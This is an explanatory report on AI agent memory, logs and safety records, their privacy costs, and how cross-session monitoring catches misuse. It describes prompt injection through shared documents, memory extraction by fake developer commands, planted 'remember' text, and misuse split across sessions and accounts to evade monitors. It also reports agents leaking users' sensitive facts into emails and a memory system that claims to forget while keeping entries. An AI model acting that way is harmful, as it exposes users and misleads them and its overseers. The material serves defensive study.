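# Persistent AI agent memory: tracing misuse and protecting user privacy

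## What is an agent's memory, and how does it differ from a log?

An AI agent is software built around a large language model, a program that produces text. Unlike a plain chatbot, it can also act on someone's behalf by searching, sending email, editing files or buying things. An agent's memory is the information it keeps about a user from one session to the next. Early chat assistants started every conversation with no such information, but OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now keep it, so a user who has mentioned a gluten allergy once doesn't have to mention it again.

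Companies that provide agents also keep other records about the same people, for different purposes. They log what users type and what the agent does, and they save notes about accounts that look dangerous. Some researchers also want agents to carry credentials that third parties can check. Any of these records might help catch and identify a user who uses an agent for fraud or violence, but they also describe, often in intimate detail, people who did nothing wrong. People disagree about whether the accountability is worth the loss of privacy, and their disagreement is hard to follow when "memory" refers to all of these records.

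### How memory works

The model almost never learns from users as they talk, as the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, although many users assume it does. Its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same whatever a user types. The application around the model saves notes and includes some of them with a later message for the model to reread, which feels like remembering.

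*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. When a session ends, the system stores the user's own words, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of the session, depending on the designer's choice. It also converts each stored piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the user returns with a new question, the system converts the question into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones using cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, treated as vectors, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The system then copies the best matches (between one and six in the paper's experiments) into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. A request for a restaurant can therefore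 bring back a note about gluten even if the request didn't mention food allergies.

Commercial products depart from this scheme. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported in May 2025 that ChatGPT kept a running summary of old chats and placed it in every new conversation, and did not appear to search the chats by similarity. A year later, OpenAI's *Dreaming* described a background process that draws on many conversations and updates what it has stored about the user over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. Anthropic's Claude saves information on its own or on request, and keeps a separate memory for each of a user's projects.

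All of these designs select and rewrite information. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the process into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation (F) selects whatever might be useful later from the latest events φ. Evolution (E) merges the result with the existing memory M, resolves contradictions and discards what has little value. The new memory is therefore E(F(M, φ)), and in general nobody can recover the old one from it. A log, by contrast, adds new entries at the end and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The distinction is not always clear, since a very simple memory may also just accumulate raw observations, but the products on the market have moved away from that.

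An agent works better with a compact, up-to-date memory, but accountability requires knowing where each item came from, when it was valid and what it later influenced. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes this tension central to its account of memory as evidence. If the system did not store each item's history at the time, no later audit can supply it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that an auditor can inspect the memory's current contents but can only guess which item led to an action last month.

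### Three other records

An activity log is a time-ordered record of prompts, outputs and actions, kept by either the provider or the organisation that runs the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that the log include inputs, every call to an outside tool with its parameters, outputs and outcomes, and the reasoning in between, including plans that the agent considered and dropped. It also recommends making logs tamper-evident, so that any later alteration leaves a trace. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the layer that coordinates them responsible for keeping their logs consistent. This is guidance, and a given product may log far less.

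A safety record is what a misuse-detection system stores about an account, such as a flag, a risk score or the conversation that set off the alarm. Anthropic keeps flagged chats and their scores much longer than ordinary chats. OpenAI uses a newer kind of record called a safety summary, a short factual note on earlier conversations that is written by a model trained for the task and consulted only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) distinguishes these notes from memory and personalisation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not stop the company's "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations.

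An agent identifier is a label or credential that shows a website, a bank or another agent which agent it is dealing with and, in some designs, who is responsible for it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services, had no standard way to authenticate an agent when the think tank New America wrote its brief *AI Agents and Memory*. The brief mentions one proposed remedy, "Know-Your-Agent" checks modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers.

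| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | Can the user see it? | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | The agent's software, sometimes at the user's request | The model, the provider and, in part, the user | In part, often as a summary that the user can edit | What the system now holds about the user, true or false |
| Activity log | The provider or the organisation running the agent | Authorised staff, and outsiders with the legal power to demand it | Usually the chat history; the rest varies by product | What went in, what came out and what the agent did under an account, and when |
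| Safety record | Automated classifiers and human reviewers | Safety staff and, in some designs, the model | Not through the memory controls | That a system or a reviewer judged some activity suspicious |
| Agent identifier | Whoever issues the credential | Any service or person the agent deals with | Depends on the design | Which agent acted and, in some designs, who answers for it |

### One fraud in four records

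In an invented case, a man signs up for an assistant under the name Mark and connects a mailbox. Over three weeks and about forty sessions, he has the assistant draft messages to Ruth, a widow in Leeds. In the first week the messages are friendly. In the second they become affectionate, and Mark asks for help with a story about his work as an engineer on an oil platform. In the third he has the assistant write and send a note about a trading site where he says he has made good money. Ruth moves to an encrypted messaging app at his suggestion, a colleague of Mark's takes over, and her savings are gone within a month.

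Apart from the email access, the case is close to what *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports from interviews with 145 insiders of the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal syndicates run these frauds. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish the tone of drafts, translate, and write replies to messages they pasted in from victims. Low-level workers find the victims and win their trust, then senior staff take over for the theft.

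Mark's agent memory might hold three lines: he is close to Ruth, who gardens; he likes a warm, unhurried tone; he works offshore as an engineer. The last line is his cover story, which the system has stored as a fact about him. The memory doesn't include the messages or show which ones were sent. Mark can also correct or delete entries, so a suspect can edit this record. Claude's memory also leaves out anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy, according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Under such a rule, a system that is better at recognising the fraud will keep less of it in memory.

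The activity log records far more. A full log contains every prompt and draft, and the call to the mailbox that sent the note about the trading site, with its recipient and the minute it went out. It stops when Ruth changes apps, so it has no record of the colleague or the money. It also cannot show who was at the keyboard, or why. Most of the low-level workers in the study by Gressel and colleagues had been trafficked into the job, and 30 of the 34 later interviewees described being told to connect through a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. The workers also routinely copied the draft and pasted it into another app by hand. If Mark had done this, the log would end at the draft and would not prove that he sent it.

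The safety record may well be empty for the first two weeks. Gressel and colleagues ran moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta over 250 synthetic seven-day conversations that covered the stages before any money changes hands. None of the tools made a correct detection. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but every flag the researchers inspected was a mistake; it labelled a message containing "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The test was limited because a language model wrote the conversations and the tools checked each message separately. The tools are also filters that companies offer to developers, and may be weaker than whatever the same companies run on their own accounts. Still, the test shows how hard it is to detect this kind of fraud from single messages. In Mark's case, the first real entry might come with the trading site in week three. OpenAI's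 safety summaries would probably add nothing, since in May 2026 they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not fraud.

If Mark's agent had carried an identifier and Ruth's mail service had displayed it, she would have seen that an automated agent from a named provider had sent the message. That might have been enough to end the romance. The police would also have known which company to ask. But the identifier would not have contained any of the three weeks of conversation, and copying and pasting the text leaves it out.

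### Traceability, and its opposites

Tracing Ruth's loss back to the person who caused it takes three steps. The first is detection, which means noticing that some activity is probably misuse. Ruth's bank or her daughter may do this rather than the AI provider. The second is linking, which means establishing that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same actor. A shared login already links forty sessions, but if the provider closes the account and Mark opens another, linking the two accounts is much harder. The third is attribution, which means establishing the person or organisation responsible. This could be the man himself, identified by his legal name, or the syndicate that gave him the script and the login. Traceability is the ability to complete all three steps. An identity-linked record, which ties activity to an account, a credential or a verified person, helps most with linking.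 It helps less with attribution because several people can share an account and a thief can use someone else's.

The privacy literature has precise terms for the obstacles on this route. Researchers introduced them in the 1980s, and *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) later gave them consistent definitions. A person is anonymous when an observer cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people who might have done the same thing, called the anonymity set. If the provider could establish from its logs only that one of a thousand customers wrote to Ruth, Mark would be anonymous among the thousand. Two actions are unlinkable when the observer cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related. If the thousand customers are equally likely senders, two messages to Ruth are unlinkable as long as the observer's estimate of the probability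 that one person sent both stays near 1 in 1,000.

A pseudonym is any identifier other than a real name, such as "Mark". Ruth can link all the messages Mark sends her without knowing who he is. Pfitzmann and Hansen treat pseudonymity as the whole range between full anonymity and full accountability. A person's position in that range depends on how widely they reuse the pseudonym and who knows it is theirs. Someone who uses a new pseudonym for each transaction is close to anonymous, while someone who uses the same one everywhere gradually builds up a profile. A third party can also check the holder's legal identity in advance and promise to reveal it only under stated conditions, so a pseudonymous user can still be held accountable. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, suggests that a pseudonym may be enough for one action while a regulated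 transaction calls for strong proof of identity.

All of these properties depend on who is observing and what that observer can already see. Mark is a stranger to Ruth, but the provider knows him as a paying customer. Deleting his name from the log would do little to hide him from anyone who can read it, because all forty sessions mention Ruth, the garden and the oil platform. Pfitzmann and Hansen note more generally that shared phrases, style or a recurring grammatical error can link messages even after the sender's label is removed. They also assume that the observer forgets nothing, so anonymity, once lost, does not return.

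### The case for lasting records and the case against

People who want lasting records point out that some harm can't be seen within a single session. One request for a warm reply to a widow is innocent, but someone who sees forty of them together, followed by a trading site, can tell that something is wrong. OpenAI makes this argument about violence and self-harm, where a later conversation may look benign without the earlier one. Gressel and colleagues make it about fraud, and want detectors that follow the whole course of a conversation. Records also matter after the harm, when someone is trying to find the person responsible. Gressel and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind these frauds are ever caught. In 2024 Chan and co-authors categorized the visibility measures needed to oversee agents and outlined some mechanisms, but *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes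 that they did not build a complete audit system.

The first argument against keeping these records is that a provider does not know in advance which account is Mark's, so it has to keep the records of all its users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of them, and misuse this serious is rare. An honest engineer on an oil platform who is courting a widow and wants help with his spelling could have a log indistinguishable from Mark's for two weeks. New America also worries about what agents infer and carry from one service to another, such as a health condition guessed from a calendar entry or a habit of spending impulsively in busy weeks. Users often cannot see that these inferences exist, let alone correct them.

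Defenders of the records can answer that nobody will read the engineer's log unless something flags it. Their critics reply that this is a promise about how the provider will behave, and that the log exists whether or not the provider keeps that promise. A classifier can flag the engineer by mistake, and a court can order the company to hand over his messages, whatever its original reasons for keeping them.

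## What do providers store about users, and does deletion remove it?

The longer a provider keeps its records, the more a mistaken flag or a court order can expose. ChatGPT keeps a conversation, archived or not, until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives no expiry date for Claude chats that users don't delete, only the general rule that the company keeps personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary". People who never delete their conversations can expect either company to hold years of them.

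Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves up to 30 days to erase it from their systems. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the 30-day limit doesn't cover chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Anthropic may keep a chat longer to comply with the law, resolve a dispute or enforce its usage policy.

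Both products also offer a private mode. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describe conversations that stay out of the user's history and add nothing to memory. The companies still keep a copy for a time. A temporary chat can also draw on what ChatGPT already remembers, unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before typing the first message.

These periods applied in late 2026:

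| Product | Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ordinary or archived chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| ChatGPT | Log of a saved memory that the user deleted | Up to 30 days, for safety and debugging |
| ChatGPT | Details remembered from past chats, once the user switches that feature off | Up to 30 days |
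| ChatGPT | Safety summary (announced May 2026) | "A limited time", with no figure |
| Claude | Chat that the user deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Claude | Incognito chat | 30 days by default |
| Claude | Chat that the user allows Anthropic to train models on | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Claude | Feedback, such as a thumbs-down, with its data | 5 years |
| Claude | Chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
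| Claude | Risk score attached to a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic can therefore keep a risk score for five years after deleting the conversation it describes. If a classifier flagged the honest engineer on the oil platform by mistake, the company could still hold the score in year six, when nobody could reread the chat to see that it was harmless. Anthropic applies the same two periods to its business products, although some business customers have arranged for zero data retention. Zero data retention became the subject of a dispute in 2026.

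### Memory has its own controls

Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* reports that Claude builds memories for all users by default. A user who turns this off can either pause memory, which keeps existing entries but stops Claude from using them, or reset it, which permanently erases them. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* adds that users can edit or delete single entries by topic, and that Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory unless the user opts in. Anthropic says a separate setting controls whether Claude can search the text of old chats.

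ChatGPT can store one fact in several places. If a user uploads a hospital letter and asks for help with a reply, the diagnosis may be in the chat, a saved memory, the memory summary, the file library and a connected Gmail account. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the saved memory or the file, so OpenAI tells users to go through each place. A button labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the fact up less often but deletes nothing. Switching memory off doesn't delete the chats either, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user later switches it back on.

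Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also remember users by default. Copilot has a button that deletes all memories. Google's documentation described a similar button for Gemini, but *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial agents, reports that the button was missing from the researchers' accounts in mid-2026. They had to delete the account's chat activity instead.

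Always-on agents widen the range of material a provider may hold. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents that take on continuing responsibilities. Each has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects. A chat mostly contains what the user chose to type, but an agent with access to a mailbox also handles messages from other people, who never agreed to this. In ChatGPT, disconnecting an app stops future access but does not delete old conversations that used its content. If dots follow the same rule, OpenAI will still hold some of a mailbox's contents after the user disconnects it.

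Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold to employers, writes an entry to the organisation's audit log whenever a memory changes, and Microsoft applies the same retention and search rules to memories as to email. Microsoft wants investigators to be able to trace a fact from the document Copilot processed, to what it stored, to the later answers that the memory influenced, mainly for security reasons. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, an attacker hides instructions in a shared document. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, the assistant copies the attacker's text into its memory and begins passing on the user's schedule.

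Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems*, a guide for developers, recommends logging every creation, reading, change and deletion of a memory, with the identity, time and source, and keeping enough history to restore an earlier state. It also tells developers never to infer a user's health, race, religion or politics, and to store such facts only when the user has stated them. The guide acknowledges that logging on this scale conflicts with keeping as little data as possible. A history that can restore an earlier state has to include memories the user has since deleted.

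### What the memory page leaves out

Users can only delete what they know about, and most would look for it on the page where the product lists its memories. Jarin and colleagues tested how complete that page is. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including favourite food, bank account, immigration status and self-harm. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an uncommon illness in a young adult, so that an agent would be unlikely to guess them.

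In June and July 2026 the researchers posed as these people on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They held ordinary conversations of 10 to 14 turns. A persona might mention an illness while asking for help with an email, but never asked the agent to remember anything. In a second round, the persona pasted in a document or old email containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked the agent to summarise or rewrite it. In total, the audit took about 3,800 conversations.

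The researchers then deleted the chat histories to isolate the agents' lasting memory, and looked for the 83 attributes in three ways. They read the memory page, asked the agent "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each attribute by name, telling the agent to state it exactly. The figures below are percentages of the 83 attributes, and the gaps between them are in percentage points.

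| Agent | On the memory page | Drawn out by targeted questions | Gap | Gap after pasted "remember" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 | 42.2 |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 | 18.1 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 | 28.9 |

The average gap after ordinary conversations was 21.2 points. For ChatGPT, the page listed 33 attributes, the general question revealed 26, and the targeted questions revealed 59. A user who relied on the page would have seen little more than half of what the targeted questions revealed.

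Claude's page was incomplete even though its gap was zero. The page and the targeted questions each turned up 21 attributes, but all three methods together turned up 26, so the page was missing five. Copilot's gap shrank after the pasted text because its page had begun to list things, even though the product was storing more. The researchers found 39.8% of the attributes in Copilot before the pasted text and 65.1% after it.

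The pasted text also led some products to store personal information that they had not stored after ordinary conversations, even though the personas had only asked for a summary or a rewrite. Claude went from storing none of the personas' identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, to storing half of them. Gemini went from storing none of the sensitive life events to storing all of them.

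A test like this gives only indirect evidence about storage, because the researchers had no access to the companies' servers and worked only from the agents' answers. If ChatGPT repeats a rare diagnosis in a new conversation, some system at OpenAI must still hold it, but the researchers can't tell which one from the answer. They had deleted the chats, but OpenAI can take 30 days to erase a chat, so some answers may have come from conversations awaiting erasure rather than from a hidden memory. An agent could also guess a few attributes, such as gender or marital status.

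The test can also miss stored data. When asked directly, Copilot answered that it had no birth date for one persona, then gave the date when the researchers reworded the request. Questioning the agent also can't reveal what is in the activity log or the safety records. The figures are therefore best read as a rough minimum for what the companies held. With two personas on free accounts, a difference of a few points between products means little, but a 30-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

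### Deletion can be slow, or it can miss a copy

Jarin and colleagues next deleted everything the products allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again. After ordinary conversations, the share of targeted questions answered correctly fell from 10.3% to zero for Gemini and from 10.1% to 0.6% for Claude. For ChatGPT it fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and the product still brought up one persona's ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from their parents. Indirect and high-pressure prompts still drew a planted fact from Gemini 2.9% of the time.

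In Copilot accounts with ordinary conversations, deletion barely changed the figure, which went from 24.8% to 23.8%, but in accounts with pasted text it fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The same procedure on the same product should not produce such different results. Erasure may have reached some accounts sooner than others. In any case, 48 hours is well within the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves for deletion. The audit shows that deletion was not immediate, but proving that it had failed would require repeating the audit after a month or more.

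Chen and colleagues found a problem that waiting would not fix. They tested experimental agents rather than commercial products, so they could inspect the memory. They inserted random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, which no model could have learned in training, into 500 sets of old chats. They then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, by asking what the agent recalled about the user, and by sending a fake developer command to print the memory. The extraction rate for each kind of attack is the share of planted codes that appear word for word in the agent's replies. They also measured personalisation recall, which is how often the agent correctly answered questions that depended on the user's past.

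The researchers varied how much the system compressed each session before storing it and how many stored pieces it retrieved for each question. When the system stored the user's exact words, retrieving more pieces helped both the user and the attacker. With Google's Gemma 3 12B model, retrieving six pieces instead of one raised recall from 46% to 66% and the extraction rate from 47% to about 90%.

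When the system instead stored only a summary listing key facts, the extraction rate for Gemma, averaged over the retrieval settings, fell from 73% to 29%, while recall fell only from 57% to 52%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same result. Reducing each session to a single sentence lowered extraction to 2% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 27% for Gemma. If the summary left out a code, retrieving more pieces did not recover it.

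This result probably overstates how much summarisation protects privacy. A good summary leaves out a meaningless code but keeps a diagnosis or a divorce, because those facts are useful later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their codes are unlike the facts people ask a system to delete.

Summaries also make deletion harder. When the researchers deleted a code from only the original conversation, they could still recover it from the summary in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as when they deleted nothing. The summary is a separate text with its own embedding, so deleting the original doesn't change it. The researchers measured the extraction rate after deletion separately for originals and summaries, and reported the higher rate. Each of three remedies reduced that rate to zero: rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, deleting the summary, or blanking out the code wherever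 it appeared. The deletion test covered only 50 cases, and searching for exact codes would not detect a secret that a summary had paraphrased.

All three remedies require the system to find every summary that drew on a conversation. To do this, it needs a record of where each item came from, which an auditor also needs. These provenance records are extra data about the user, but without them a system cannot reliably delete what it stores about them. For example, ChatGPT's saved memories remain after the chats they came from are deleted. OpenAI discloses this, but only on a help page.

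Some memory systems are designed to keep a copy of what users delete. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems that developers can build into their agents, including the team's own prototype, MilaMem. When a user asks MilaMem to forget something, it hides the matching entries from search and reports that it has done so, but the entries remain in its raw log.

### Facts that surface in the wrong place

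An agent with memory can reveal a user's secrets to people the user knows, even without a data breach. For example, a user might tell their agent about a miscarriage while looking for medical advice, and months later the agent might mention it in an email to the user's manager about missed deadlines. This would violate what privacy researchers call contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it.

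Jarin and colleagues showed that a commercial product can leak stored facts about a user. They connected Gemini to an email account and prompted it to write to an outside recipient, counting a leak only when the email contained a planted fact that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. Gemini leaked in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including emergency surgery after a miscarriage, heavy drinking with blackouts, and a student's immigration status. Gemini was much less likely to leak names and numbers than life events. The researchers wrote prompts meant to draw the facts out and had filled the memory with pasted "remember" text, so the 31.9% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The other four agents did not send emails on their own in these tests, so the researchers could not compare them.

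ChatGPT may also pass on remembered details less noticeably, by using them to word a web search. OpenAI gives location and diet as examples. Most users would want this for a restaurant search, but a remembered illness could reach a search engine in the same way.

Goel and colleagues measured how common such leaks are across memory systems. They gave an agent 729 writing tasks, each with a recipient and a purpose, and loaded its memory with some facts that belonged in the message and some that did not. In separate tests, they asked the agent what its memory held on a topic and asked it in plain language to forget something. They varied only the memory system, keeping the agent and its language model the same.

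| Memory system | Tasks with at least one leak | Helpful answers | Score for reporting its contents | Deletion requests that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recent history given to the model | 69.0% | 94.7% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 0% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 19% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 81.6% | 0% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 82.6% | 47% |

An agent without memory leaked in only 2.9% of the tasks, but gave helpful answers in 33.9%. HippoRAG 2, which did best on several tests of recall over long histories, leaked the most. None of the systems was designed to check whether a fact belonged in the message, so a system that found more facts also included more that did not belong.

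The zeros for deletion partly reflect the set-up. Mem0 can delete an entry if a program supplies its record number, but the researchers' connection to Mem0 did not offer that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes only when it receives the exact text. A developer could build a working delete button on either, but telling the agent to forget something, as a user naturally would, did not work. Requests to correct a fact worked less than 4% of the time on every system. That test was strict because the agent also had to update other facts that depended on the corrected one, and it failed if it mentioned the old version alongside the new.

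Goel and colleagues reduced leaks by adding a second language model to MilaMem. This model checked each retrieved memory and let sensitive facts through only when the task clearly needed them. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. The share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46.0%. The reduction in leaks was worth the loss in helpfulness, though nearly a third of the tasks still leaked.

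### Are user controls enough?

Providers can reply that users don't have to accept any of this, because they can switch memory off, open a temporary chat, delete an entry or keep their work in separate projects. A careful user who knows these settings can reduce the risk a great deal. Deletion removed nearly everything the auditors could extract from Claude, and later chats can't draw on a temporary chat unless the user saves it.

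Most people never choose what is stored, because the agent chooses first. Jarin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ChatGPT's memory, which found that users had not asked for 96% of the entries and that 28% contained personal information. A user who wants to delete entries starts from a page that may show only half of them.

Deletion also works poorly for a fact that should be available in one setting but not in another. A person with diabetes may want the agent to remember it when suggesting recipes but leave it out of a job application. If they delete the entry, the agent can't use it for recipes either. Claude's separate project memories help, as does a similar option in ChatGPT, but users must divide their conversations into projects in advance. A standing instruction would work better if the software enforced it. Goel and colleagues tested instructions such as "Do not retain the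 user's health information". Plain MilaMem had no way to follow them. With a filter on what it stored, it later recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost about the same share of the permitted ones.

Memory controls belong to the account holder, but much of what an agent stores is about other people. Mark's assistant, for example, stores notes about Ruth's garden and her widowhood. She doesn't know the notes exist, and without an account she can't view or delete them. Mark's settings also don't stop him from using the notes against her.

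### What is left for an investigator

Since users decide when most chats are deleted, providers will tend to keep more about people with nothing to hide. The honest engineer has no reason to delete his messages, so they may stay on file for years. If Mark deletes his chats on the day Ruth's money is stolen, the police may have 30 days or less before the provider erases them, and victims of this kind of fraud often take longer than that to realize what has happened. If he used temporary chats from the start, the friendly messages from the first week could be gone before the theft. A flag would give the police more time, because Anthropic can keep flagged chats for two years even if the user deletes them. But someone has to notice the fraud while the chats still exist, and the moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested did not detect it at all.

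The memory store might reveal more about Mark than he realises, including facts he believes he has deleted, but it would be a poor substitute for the missing chats. An agent's statement that a user works offshore doesn't show when or in which conversation the user said so, or whether it was true. The information may not even have come from the user. Pasted text alone was enough to fill the memories of the commercial agents, so if Mark pasted in a message from Ruth that began "Remember that I lost my husband in March", his assistant might record the bereavement as his. Attackers can also plant entries. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, MilaMem without a filter withstood only 40% of attempts to steer its answers with false memories.

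An audit log of memory changes, like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would help settle such questions because it records when each change took place. But Copilot is a workplace product, and the employer holds the log. A man who signs up for a consumer assistant under the name Mark has no employer watching the account.

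## Does linking sessions together catch misuse that single sessions hide?

Before Ruth's money is gone, probably only the provider's monitoring software is checking an account like Mark's. If that software reviews each session separately and keeps nothing from it, it cannot connect steps that each look harmless. To catch a project made of such steps, the provider has to keep some information from earlier sessions until the later ones take place.

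Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that linking sessions catches misuse that single sessions hide. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models for 30 days by arguing that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers can "zoom out across many requests". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) starts from the same premise but proposes that business customers control access to the text.

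A monitor that keeps no record of earlier sessions, almost by definition, can't combine evidence across them. We still need evidence on how much misuse is split into harmless-looking pieces, and on whether a provider can link those pieces without also catching too many other people. The argument for linking sessions doesn't show that a provider needs full conversations, years of history or the user's legal name, because a single number carried over from one session to the next would also be a record.

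### Cases from the companies' own files

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. The cell test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In another, an Iranian developer of surveillance tools made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten. The safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the work into smaller sessions, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions.

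The case closest to Mark's is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The apps promised human matches, but about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and any single conversation looked like flirtation, with no sign of the deception or the money-making. The scheme was visible only in the number of characters and the business around them.

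Other operators spread their activity across many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A case in Kenya involved linking activity across two companies. Anthropic found a campaign of fake grassroots posts there after OpenAI passed on a tip about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case from November 2025, in which attackers with thirty targets worldwide gave Claude small tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The paper also lists OpenAI's October 2025 threat report among the disclosures in which this kind of misuse features prominently.

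Company statements are the only evidence for all of these cases. They establish that people divide harmful work into innocent-looking parts, but not how often linking sessions catches them. Anthropic usually attributes a discovery to "internal investigations" without naming the first clue, and some discoveries began with an outside tip. A Moscow procurement manager's requests for quotes and supplier lists were, in Anthropic's phrase, "individually mundane". But the same manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls, and a single briefing would have been enough to reveal the misuse.

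The companies also don't publish how many innocent accounts they examined, but Anthropic's report contains two hints. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which it had to look through to find the few worrying ones.

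### What experiments add

For separate accounts, Brown and colleagues came closest to running an experiment that varied only the monitor's access to history. They had one AI system divide difficult tasks from computer-security benchmarks among others, so that no single conversation revealed the aim. They hid these conversations among ordinary ones, mostly from coding agents, and compared two monitors that used the same language model as a judge.

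The standard monitor scored each conversation by itself. The monitor with history scored each conversation the same way, then converted it into an embedding and grouped it with similar conversations from any account. Once a group had accumulated enough suspicion, a language model read its most suspicious conversations together and decided whether to allow the latest request. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

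| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without history | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With history | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Without history | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With history | 65.8% | 1.47% |

History improved the monitor's performance by about eleven points in the harder test. It also helped the monitor catch attacks about 30% earlier. At a more aggressive setting, the monitor with history caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of ordinary conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same catch rate.

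Six testers then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off as the conversation grew longer. The testers tended to reuse their attempts when they changed accounts, which gave the monitor repeated attempts to match.

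This design links conversations by similarity and needs no names or logins. That makes users less exposed in one respect, but the service may refuse someone's request partly because of what strangers wrote. The results come from simulated traffic in one field, computer security. The design's advantage also shrank as ordinary traffic grew, and real traffic surely has far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each attack conversation. Even at 100 to 1, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% meant about 400 wrong refusals for every 272 attack conversations.

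Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether seeing the history within a single conversation helps monitors detect misuse, using about 6,200 transcripts that a language model helped generate. They measured AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On all nine models they tried, monitors that saw the whole conversation had an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher than monitors that saw one message at a time.

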